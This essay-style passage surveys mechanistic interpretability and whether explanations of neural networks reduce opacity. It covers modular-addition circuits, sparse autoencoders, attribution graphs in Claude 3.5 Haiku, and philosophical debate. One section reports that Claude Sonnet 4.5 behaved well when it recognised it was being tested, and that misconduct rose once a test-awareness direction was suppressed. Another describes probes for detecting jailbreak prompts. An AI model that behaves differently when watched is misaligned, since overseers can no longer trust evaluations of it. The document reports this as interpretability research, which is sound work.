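Within months, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that networks could solve the same task differently. Their paper, *The Clock and the Pizza*, calls the angle-adding algorithm the Clock. They trained a similar transformer to add modulo 59, but fixed its attention so that it always mixed the two numbers equally. This network also placed numbers on circles, but it then took the midpoint between the two points.

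The midpoint lies in the direction halfway between the two angles, or in the opposite direction, so doubling its angle gives w(a + b) in either case. Its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. Zhong and colleagues called this algorithm the Pizza, because the midpoints for each sum fall into a pair of opposite slices of the circle. It gives an answer c the score

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

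The extra factor makes the two algorithms easy to tell apart. With p = 7 and k = 1, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for every pair of numbers. The Pizza gives it a score of 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 5 + 2, because 5 and 2 are almost opposite each other on the circle and their midpoint is close to the centre. In the network with fixed attention, the scores depended on a − b in this way. When the researchers isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent.

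The design of a network influences which algorithm it learns. The Clock has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention makes possible. The Pizza needs only absolute values, and two ordinary units can produce one, since |x| = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0). As Zhong and colleagues increased the strength of attention, their networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks switched at higher strengths. Some networks seemed to use both.

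Many of their networks did not fit either description. Of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly, only 34 per cent passed a strict test for circular embeddings, and among networks with two to four layers the figure was between 6 and 12 per cent. In some of the others the numbers lay along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these for later analysis. So the 2023 explanation was right about the networks Nanda and colleagues had examined, but nobody could assume it held for another network trained on the same sums.

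### Completing and unifying the accounts

The early accounts were also incomplete. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) objected that these accounts described what goes into the layer of ordinary units and what comes out, but not how the layer turns one into the other. Zhong and colleagues had tried every input to confirm that the layer doubles the angle. Yip and colleagues think such a check gives no understanding of how the layer works, and it becomes impractical when there are many inputs.

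They found the missing step in Pizza networks by looking at the angles in the weights. Each unit mostly handles one frequency and has its own angle φ. Apart from a factor that all units of that frequency share, its activation is max(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ), 0), and its output weight for the answer c is close to cos(wc + 2φ). The angle in the output weight is almost exactly twice the one in the input. The units' angles are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so adding up their contributions approximates an integral:

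∫ max(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ), 0) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π. Each unit acts as one thin rectangle under a curve, as in the approximations that students use to learn integration. If 50 units had perfectly even angles, their sum would differ from the integral by less than half of one per cent of its largest value. The angles in trained networks are less regular, but Yip and colleagues could still limit the size of the error without running the layer on every input. They report that the interpretation also holds for another 150 transformers.

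The following year, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one procedure. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, an old result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a small set, and the two sets share only one number.

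A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors to use this way, but the networks do something similar. A unit with a given frequency is active only for a group of answers close together on that frequency's circle. Units with other frequencies pick out different groups, and the right answer is the one the groups share. McCracken and colleagues proved that a few frequencies are enough. Suppose we choose frequencies at random and want at least an even chance that every wrong answer scores below the right one by more than a tenth of the maximum. By their formula, 4 frequencies are enough for a modulus of 113, and 12 for a modulus of a million. The theorem assumes that units behave like waves. They tested this assumption on networks with one to four layers, using many moduli and random starting points.

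Whether this shows that all the networks use the *same* algorithm depends on how much detail an algorithm includes. The Clock and the Pizza still compute different intermediate values, but McCracken and colleagues unify them by describing both at a level that omits this difference. Similarly, two programs can search a maze by the same strategy but store their lists differently. Knowing the algorithm at either level might count as Creel's functional transparency.

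Researchers have also been wrong about small networks. McCracken and colleagues recount how one team extended the Clock to networks that combine permutations (reorderings of a list) and proposed a general mechanism for all such tasks. Another team, led by Dashiell Stander, reverse-engineered networks trained under identical conditions and found a different mechanism. Méloux and colleagues showed that several interpretations can fit one small network. An explanation therefore needs a stricter test than fitting the data that suggested it.

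### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

One such test measures how much an explanation shortens a proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. Anyone can prove a network's accuracy by running it on all 16,777,216 possible inputs, but that proof is very long and requires no understanding of the network.

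Inspection showed that the networks work in two steps. An attention head first gives larger numbers more weight, multiplying the weight by about 3.4 for each increase of 1. It then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. For the input 20, 35, 12, 36, the number 36 gets about 77 per cent of the weight, 35 gets nearly all the rest, and the network's answer is 36.

Gross and colleagues used this knowledge to prove that a network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. They had to assume the worst possible behavior from any part of the network that a proof did not account for, so a poor explanation gave a weak guarantee. Because the network mixes its inputs by attention, it must be right on certain complicated inputs if it is right on the simpler ones they are built from, each with at most three different numbers. One proof uses this to reduce the number of cases from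 64⁴ to roughly 64³. A shorter proof also uses the finding that the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size.

| Proof | Operations | Time at one operation a second | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 4.5 million years | 99.9% |
| Use the division into attention and copying | 2²⁵ | about 1 year | 95.3% |
| Use almost the whole explanation | 2²¹ | 24 days | 70.2% |

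These times come from simple arithmetic, and nobody would do this work by hand, but they bear on the argument that humans cannot survey a long computation. A person could check the second proof in about a year. That proof covers every possible input, even though the person would never have followed the network's computation on most of them.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing proofs. Shorter proofs tended to need more understanding of the network. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was usually better when the explanation was more faithful to the network's internal computation. The method therefore offers a way to measure San Pedro's degrees of opacity, at least for networks whose right answer is exactly specified. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend the method as a test of any causal explanation of a network, since it favors both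 accuracy and simplicity.

The fall from 99.9 to 70.2 per cent shows how much the explanation leaves out. The networks contain many small irregularities that look like noise and hardly affect the answers. A proof has to allow for the worst way these could combine, and the worst case grows quickly from one component to the next. In one attempt, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why these errors don't build up. If so, people could know how a network works, and know from testing it that the noise is harmless, without ever having an explanation of why.

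### What one explained network refutes

The modular-addition networks refute the argument that an algorithm is unknowable because training produced it. Nobody designed the Clock or Pizza algorithms, yet people know how both work. The refutation holds even though a network with one layer isn't deep, because the argument relied on how the algorithm arose, and gradient descent sets the weights of shallow and deep networks in the same way. The results also count against any claim that people cannot find meaning in weights unless someone assigned it.

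A strict reader of Humphreys can still call these networks opaque, because the wave account leaves about 5 per cent of the variation in the scores unexplained. We can ignore the unexplained part when explaining why the network adds correctly, since the network does better without it, but not when explaining why it gave a wrong answer a score of 3.1 rather than 3.2.

The network that adds modulo 113 has more than twice as many weights as the compressed image-recognition networks that, according to Lillicrap and Kording, nobody could make sense of. It has a short explanation because its task is simple enough for a child to learn as adding on a clock. Experiments on modular addition therefore cannot test their pessimism about more complicated tasks.

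The researchers also already had the concepts they needed. Mathematicians have broken signals into waves for two centuries, so Nanda and colleagues could recognise what the network was doing. Boge worried about networks that learn a pattern no one has a concept for. The Pizza algorithm comes a little closer to his case, since it was new to the people who found it, but it still consists of midpoints and angles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the modular-addition work as evidence that networks sometimes learn genuine algorithms, but they accept that other networks may have memorised answers or may rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb.

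Extending the result to larger networks requires a further assumption. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar features and circuits appear in different models and tasks. If it is true, knowledge of toy networks may carry over to large ones. McCracken and colleagues found support for it within one task, and they conjecture that it holds for related mathematical tasks. Results on arithmetic provide little evidence about whether it holds for language.

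### Networks trained to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied networks closer to ordinary language models, training transformers to predict the next piece of text in Python programs. They changed the usual training by setting all but the largest weights to zero after every step, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each unit then has few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many units.

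They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as closing quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did the task well when they froze every other part of the network at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted text equally well. When they deleted a circuit and kept the rest of the network, the model did much worse on that circuit's task.

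The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's signal to the position where the closing mark belongs. This description is short enough to hold in mind, and it covers the computation down to individual weights.

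One circuit closes nested lists of brackets. The model estimates how deeply it is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Knowing this, the researchers could say what would happen if something changed, which Beisbart's Susan could not. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Very long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

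A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. The meaninglessness of individual weights that Boge and others noticed therefore depends partly on how engineers train a network.

But these results come from favourable cases. Gao and colleagues wrote the tasks themselves and worked by hand through three circuits chosen because they looked simple. Each took about a day. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a researcher might trace it without knowing the task in advance. The bracket circuit has 283 such connections, plus more than 1,200 in parts that the simplified account leaves out, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without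 that knowledge.

Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Making the models larger improved the trade-off between readability and ability, but the researchers had not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect such models ever to match the most capable ones.

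A sparse model is also a different network from the dense one that people want to understand. Gao and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with simple functions that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type. A second example, about when a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well.

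Gao and colleagues hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and to look for the same patterns in stronger models. But they concede that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

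## What has been explained inside large language models

Nanda and colleagues could run their clock-arithmetic network on every possible input, and they knew the right answers in advance. Researchers who study large language models have neither advantage. When they report that they have understood something inside a model, they may mean that they found a feature, explained how the model produced one answer, or explained the whole model. The difference matters for opacity because Humphreys's definition applies to processes. A complete explanation of one answer would end the opacity of that computation, but the model's other computations could stay opaque.

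### Finding features

Most units in a language model respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) attributes this partly to *superposition*, in which the model represents more concepts than it has units and so spreads each concept over many of them.

A layer with two units can hold three concepts in this way if each concept has its own direction:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87)

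If only the first concept is present, with strength 2, the activations are (2, 0). To read a concept's strength, we multiply each activation by the matching number in the concept's direction, add the products, and replace a negative total with zero. The readings for the three concepts are 2, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two concepts are both present with strength 2, the activations are (1, 1.73) and the readings are 1, 1 and 0. We identify the right concepts, but at half their strength. Superposition therefore works well only when few concepts are present at once.

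In a real model, nobody knows the directions beforehand. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small extra network that tries to find them. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text, record the activations x of one layer, and train the autoencoder to do the following:

1. Give each of its features a strength, fᵢ = max(eᵢ · x + bᵢ, 0), where the autoencoder learns the weights eᵢ and the constant bᵢ. It usually has many more features than the layer has units.
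2. Rebuild the activations from the features, x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and has length 1.
3. Keep the following loss as low as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, which pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each activation from only a few of them. Afterwards, a person or another language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and labels it, for example, as "Texas".

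The penalty makes the autoencoder understate the strength of concepts and miss weak ones. Suppose a concept of strength s has a direction to itself. The autoencoder then chooses f to minimise (s − f)² + λf, which gives f = s − λ/2, or zero if s is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a concept of strength 1 appears with strength 0.8, and one of strength 0.2 disappears. Other penalties reduce this distortion, but researchers still have to trade accuracy against the number of active features.

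A label is only a hypothesis about what a feature represents. Ameisen and colleagues found features in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku that are active during addition. Based on examples of text, they thought one represented sums that end in 5. When they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, they saw that it responded to an earlier step, combining a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9. They had made many such mistakes. Nobody can run a similar check on a feature that seems to represent flattery or danger, because there is no complete list of the relevant inputs.

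### From features to a graph

Knowing which features are active does not explain how the model gets from a question to an answer. To trace the steps, Ameisen and colleagues build a *replacement model*, a copy of the language model in which readable features do the work of the ordinary units:

1. They train a *cross-layer transcoder*. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what the layers of ordinary units will put out from what goes into them, and each feature can contribute to every later layer.
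2. They put the transcoder's features in place of the ordinary units. Attention stays as it was.
3. For the prompt they want to study, they add the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one at each layer. These corrections are *error nodes*, and nobody can interpret them. They also freeze attention at the values the original model computed.
4. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. The contribution is the first feature's activation times the weight that connects the two. An activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contribute 2, for instance. A feature's total input is the sum of the contributions from words, other features and error nodes.
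5. They prune the resulting *attribution graph*, which can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Their usual settings remove about nine tenths of the nodes and lose about 20 per cent of the behaviour that the full graph explains.
6. They group features with similar roles by hand, since no automatic method did this well enough.

After the third step, the corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is no evidence that the two work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare their copy to an approximation of a curve near one point, which may be badly wrong farther away. They therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test by changing activations in the original model.

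### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In their simplest example, the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data.

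The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated others that make the model more likely to name a capital city. These and the Texas features together promoted "Austin". But some Dallas features also promoted "Austin" directly. Lindsey and colleagues then changed groups of features in the original model:

| Change | Effect |
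|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | The features for naming a capital weaken, but "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | The model gives a word that is not a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

Lindsey and colleagues obtained the California features by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The replacement is the most convincing of these tests, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not lead to Sacramento. It also shows what would have happened if one step had gone differently, which is part of understanding on Beisbart's account. The researchers chose their labels and groups before measuring any effects.

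The tests are cruder than the graphs, however. The researchers changed whole groups of features at once, and usually pushed them well below zero and chose the layer where the change had the largest effect. Their procedure also guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features, so the researchers regard the model's answers as the best evidence. We can be fairly confident that a Texas step helps to produce "Austin", but we know much less about how the individual features do this.

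Lindsey and colleagues found that, when writing a rhyming couplet, the model can choose the rhyme before it starts the second line, though they had expected it to choose only on reaching the last word. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, and when the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found features for a planned word in about half of the poems they examined.

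This is relevant to Boge's worry that researchers can only look for features they already suspect. With this method, they found something they had not been looking for, although they had a concept for it as soon as they saw it.

The explanation of how the model adds two numbers was right in outline but wrong in detail. For 36 + 59, one path in the graph estimates the size of the sum and another works out its last digit. This is closer to a collection of rules of thumb than to the single algorithm of the clock-arithmetic networks. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should give a number ending in 2, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91.

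### How much the method covers

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This rough estimate rests on their own judgment of what counted as satisfying, and it does not mean that they understood a quarter of the model. They chose their published examples from the successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

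A stricter test is to run the replacement model without any error corrections and check whether it predicts the same next token as the original. Ameisen and colleagues did this with a small 18-layer model, and the two agreed 50 per cent of the time. They counted only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. This excluded the easy tokens, so the figure is probably lower than it would be for ordinary text. It does not apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

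Even small errors add up when an explanation has several steps. If error nodes supplied a fifth of the input at every step, someone could trace 64 per cent of an answer back through two steps, but only 33 per cent through five. In one graph for the 18-layer model, features and words supplied 80 per cent of the input to the nodes that mattered, but the researchers could trace only 61 per cent of the influence on the output back to the prompt.

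The paper allows a limited comparison between models of different size:

| Largest transcoder | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error (0 would be a perfect copy) | about 11.5% | 21.7% |

For each model, the error fell as Ameisen and colleagues added features to the transcoder. But Haiku's transcoder had three times as many features as the other model's, and its error was still nearly twice as large. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and a bigger transcoder might do better on Haiku. Still, these figures don't support the idea that coverage grows with model size.

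A lower reconstruction error also doesn't guarantee a more faithful explanation. When the researchers made the same change in the corrected copy and in the original, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged over the following layers. The effects differed more in size when the transcoders were larger. Adding features therefore made the copy's activations more accurate but, by this measure, made the copy slightly worse at predicting how the original would respond to a change.

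Some of the method's failures occur because it freezes attention, so it can't explain why the model attends to one word and not another. For example, if a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". Earlier research had shown that an attention head finds the previous "Aunt" and copies the word that followed it, but the graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to the later one. Similarly, when the model picked 1945 from a list of possible years for the end of the Second World War, the graph did not show how it had recognised the right option.

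In other cases, there are too many error nodes to explain the model's behavior. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malicious software, written with scrambled spelling and random capitals, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace the cause of the refusal. Unusual text like this poorly matches the transcoder's training data. Anyone worried about misuse would especially want to understand how the model handles such prompts.

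Even successful explanations take time. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and see the overall picture in one or two hours, not counting further tests. Anthropic says the work takes a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. Each graph explains only one token, so at an hour per token, an answer of 5,000 tokens would take about two and a half years of full-time work. Many tokens would need little attention, but at the reported success rate, attempts to explain many of the others would fail.

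### Google DeepMind's tests

Anthropic's researchers judged their method by the mechanisms it revealed. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead tested whether sparse autoencoders help with a task people already want done, detecting harmful requests. They tried to do this from the activations of Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters. Some requests came with a *jailbreak*, text meant to trick the model into complying. Others looked harmful but were innocent, such as an instruction to list synonyms for the words in a dangerous question.

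Their baseline was a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activations. The team trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They expected that a probe using only a few autoencoder features would do well on the new examples, because it would be less likely to fit accidental patterns.

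The probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on the new examples. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the new examples. Further training of the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

In another test, they rebuilt the activations from the autoencoder's features and trained an ordinary linear probe on the result. This probe also did significantly worse on the new examples, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information about whether a request was harmful. So the part of a network that its features leave unexplained is not always noise.

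Smith and colleagues did find the autoencoders useful for revealing that the harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether a request ended in a bracket. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with simpler methods when they looked for such accidental patterns. This and other groups' disappointing results led the DeepMind team to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

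Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the probing experiments do not test whether autoencoders break a network down correctly. He argued that even a perfect and complete list of the network's concepts might not produce probes that work better on new examples. Someone else in the discussion explained that the network may have a concept slightly different from what people mean by harmful intent. An autoencoder that found this concept would describe the network accurately and still do worse at predicting human labels.

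This objection weakens the inference from poor probes to wrong features, but it doesn't explain the missing information. The DeepMind researchers answered that they had also considered autoencoders' failures at other tasks and their known defects, and that if autoencoders were a great advance, it should not be so hard to find uses for them. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* similarly concludes that the results matter little to anyone who wants autoencoders only for discovering features, but more to anyone who hoped for wider uses.

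### From understanding to usefulness

Later in 2025, the DeepMind team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team now picks problems that matter for safety and measures its progress on concrete tasks. It reports that the approximation error of methods like sparse autoencoders "shows no signs of going away". When researchers remove one part of a network, other parts may compensate, so the experiment can understate what the removed part does. Current models also write long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, which makes their behaviour much more complicated than the prediction of one word.

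The paper's main example concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later Anthropic model. Its rate of misconduct in Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it did. Anthropic researchers compared its activations on two contrasting prompts to find a direction related to being tested. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate of misconduct rose to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

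The researchers had found a direction that represents something and affects behaviour. This partial understanding was enough to show that the original result was misleading, even though they had not explained how the model recognises a test.

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team and earlier led the work on clock arithmetic, defended the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). In the interviewer Robert Wiblin's summary, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision "is probably dead" because the technical and practical barriers are too great.

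*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 forum post, disputes the new priorities. It argues that when researchers judge their work by task performance, they keep whatever performs well, whether or not it produces understanding. It also criticizes newer methods that translate activations into written explanations. A reader cannot trace an explanation back to the part of the activation that led to it, and the translating system can make things up. A fluent description of a network's internal state can therefore sound right while misrepresenting what the network computes, as an autoencoder's label can.

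### Explaining a whole model

Nobody has come close to explaining a whole large language model. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe reverse-engineering a network as the primary goal of mechanistic interpretability, but find that most research addresses only parts of a network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions. The paper, whose authors include researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, also lists unsolved problems with the methods the field depends on.

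Researchers can't simply add attribution graphs together to map the model, because each graph holds for a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also looked for connections between features that hold for every prompt. They succeeded for the addition of small numbers, where most of the connections made sense, but mostly failed elsewhere. Millions of features share the same activations, so almost every feature has some connection to every other, and some of the strongest connections have no effect because they link features that are never active together.

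The number of parts is another obstacle. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts in which "during" is the next word, and the features became more specialised as the transcoder grew. Because of this *feature splitting*, researchers who enlarge a transcoder to reduce its errors also have more and narrower features to understand.

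Reading 30 million feature labels, at one every ten seconds for forty hours a week, would take a person about 40 years. That is far less than the 444 years calculated earlier for checking one token's arithmetic, and the labels carry meaning. But a list of labels leaves out how the features interact, and the transcoder these labels come from has an error of more than 20 per cent. These results fit well with Lillicrap and Kording's doubt that networks trained on complicated tasks have a compact description, but they can't rule out a better set of parts.

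Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, think researchers worry too much about feature splitting. Splitting is a defect only if a network has one true set of parts. They find this assumption in much of the field, including in Sharkey and colleagues' hope of "carving neural networks at their joints". Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the right level. Williams and colleagues recommend judging a set of parts by how well it helps people understand, predict and change a network for a given purpose. Smith and colleagues also doubt that a true set of concepts exists, but their doubt came from difficulties with autoencoders.

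In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a more general criticism, accusing mechanistic interpretability of being reductionist, meaning that it tries to understand a complex system through its smallest parts. Williams and colleagues use the same comparison to reply that an explanation can be mechanistic at any level, and that lower levels are no more important or real than higher ones. For example, a "Texas" group of features is already several levels above a multiplication.

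This is a good answer to the charge that the field is committed to the wrong level. It gives less reason to expect the field to succeed, because it does not show that a language model has a higher level with few enough parts for people to learn. It also does not help with what remains unexplained. Researchers can choose coarse or fine features, but if those features omit information the network uses, the account is incomplete for any purpose that depends on that information.

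Researchers can inspect the parts of a model that remain unexplained. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that mathematics and code specify a network and its training completely, so there is no gap between a theory and the physical object it describes. Researchers still cannot make the network intelligible, but even the pessimists mostly stop short of saying that they never will. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls complete reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and allows that it might work with more time and investment, which makes this a claim about present means, in the terms set out earlier.

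## Whether a higher-level explanation removes opacity

Researchers explained the clock-arithmetic networks, and the step from Dallas to Austin, by describing waves, features and circuits, without accounting for every multiplication. A strict reader of Humphreys can therefore reply that the networks are as opaque as before and only the meaning of "opaque" has changed. Philosophers of biology have faced a similar question, because biologists also explain organisms without describing every molecule.

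### Mechanisms in biology and in networks

Philosophers known as the new mechanists hold that scientists often explain why something happens by showing how it happens. A mechanism, in their sense, consists of parts and activities organised so that together they produce a phenomenon. Scientists look for one in up to three steps, which the heart can illustrate:

- *Decomposition* breaks the phenomenon into smaller functions. To pump blood, a heart has to fill, contract and stop the blood from flowing back.
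- *Localisation* assigns each function to a part. The valves stop the backflow.
- *Recomposition* puts the parts together again in a model, to see whether they produce the phenomenon.

Each part may contain a further mechanism, but the explanation doesn't have to continue indefinitely. Rabiza (2024) points out in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* that it normally stops at parts that people in the field regard as unproblematic. A cardiologist, for example, can explain the heart without going down to quantum mechanics.

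Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should study complex networks in the same way. They criticise what they call the divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers develop many separate techniques for explaining AI and pick one for each situation. One technique highlights the features of an input that mattered most for a decision. Another identifies a change that would have led to a rejected applicant being accepted. Kästner and Crook accept that such techniques are useful, but argue that applying them one by one does not reveal how the system works as a whole. They compare this to EEG, which measures the brain's electrical potentials but gives no information about its structure.

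One of Kästner and Crook's examples is CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. If someone sticks a paper label that says "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label shows where the mistake comes from, but not why the model gives the label more weight than the apple. Researchers who looked inside the model found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Kästner and Crook say that this knowledge makes the mistake easy to explain and predict, whereas ordinary reliability tests would not have revealed it in advance.

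Their main case is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Olah's team found that units in the early layers respond to simple edge-like patterns, and that later units combine these into lines, and lines into curves. To check whether the curve units responded only to certain curved objects, the team tested them with artificial images and found that the colour and filling of a shape made no difference. One researcher then set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following the same plan, and it responded to images much as the trained one did. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters but can be described in a few sentences.

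Kästner and Crook think that findings like this reduce opacity in Humphreys's sense. They define an epistemically relevant element as any robust pattern that underlies a system's behaviour and matters for an agent's goals. On this definition, the line and curve detectors avoid Beisbart's dilemma, since they are few enough to know and important enough to count. Kästner and Crook are also more hopeful about networks than about brains, because researchers can read every weight and run any experiment they like.

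Rabiza is more cautious. The curve circuit contains only about 1 per cent of InceptionV1's parameters, and success with small parts does not guarantee that anyone can decompose a whole network. Someone who knows how the parts fit together may also still not know the rules that the whole system follows. Strict mechanists demand an explanation without gaps. Rabiza accepts that explanations of networks have gaps, since they leave out the hardware, and describes them as sketches of mechanisms. Omitting the hardware is rarely a problem, although an explanation that also omits part of the computation might be inadequate.

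### Whether the parts are stable

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, doubts that the parts of a network have stable meanings. He argues that each unit helps to represent many things. In the extreme case, every weight contributes to everything the network represents, so only the network as a whole represents anything. Adding one training example, or training again from the start, changes what every unit contributes. Duede compares this to the Fourier transform, which rewrites a signal as a sum of waves, because changing the signal at one point alters all the waves. He concludes that we have no good reason to expect a single unit to have a definite meaning.

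The Fourier transform also supports the opposite conclusion. A recording of one pure note contains the note at almost every instant, but the transform reduces it to a single frequency. Similarly, a pattern that involves every unit of a network can be simple when described in the right terms, and Nanda and colleagues found five frequencies among 512 units this way. A change that reaches everywhere can also be tiny. Altering one of a thousand samples in a recording changes the strength of each wave by at most two thousandths of the change to that sample. Retraining may give the same function to different units, but researchers are explaining one trained network, whose weights stay fixed. Duede's argument is a good reason not to assign meanings to single units, but it does not show that directions and circuits lack stable roles.

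Duede allows that internal states can have functions within a network. His main claim is that we lack good reason to think they mirror parts of the world. One of his examples is a network that predicts a material's formation enthalpy, the heat released or absorbed when it forms from its elements. Its developers concluded from the activations that the first layer grouped elements as the periodic table does, and that later layers represented interactions between elements. Duede objects that they assumed the network represents such things at all. Similarly, an image classifier might recognise eagles by the blurred backgrounds common in wildlife photographs. Discovering this would explain how the classifier works but would not teach us anything about eagles.

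Williams and colleagues separate these issues by distinguishing a representation's *vehicle*, the internal state that has effects in the network, from its *content*, what that state stands for. A researcher can correctly identify a state's effects but be wrong about what it stands for. Duede's doubts are mostly about content, so they concern what we can learn about the world from a network, as Boge's doubts about internal models did. They leave open whether a mechanistic explanation makes the network itself less opaque.

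### Whether the definition has changed

If relevance depends on an agent's goals, anyone can make a system less opaque by setting less demanding goals. Kästner and Crook themselves say that fewer elements may count as relevant when little is at stake. A critic can therefore accuse researchers of finding curve detectors first and then declaring them the relevant elements. Nguyen raises a similar problem for AI research in general, asking whether explanation can remain a central requirement of rigour or whether the field needs new, less demanding standards.

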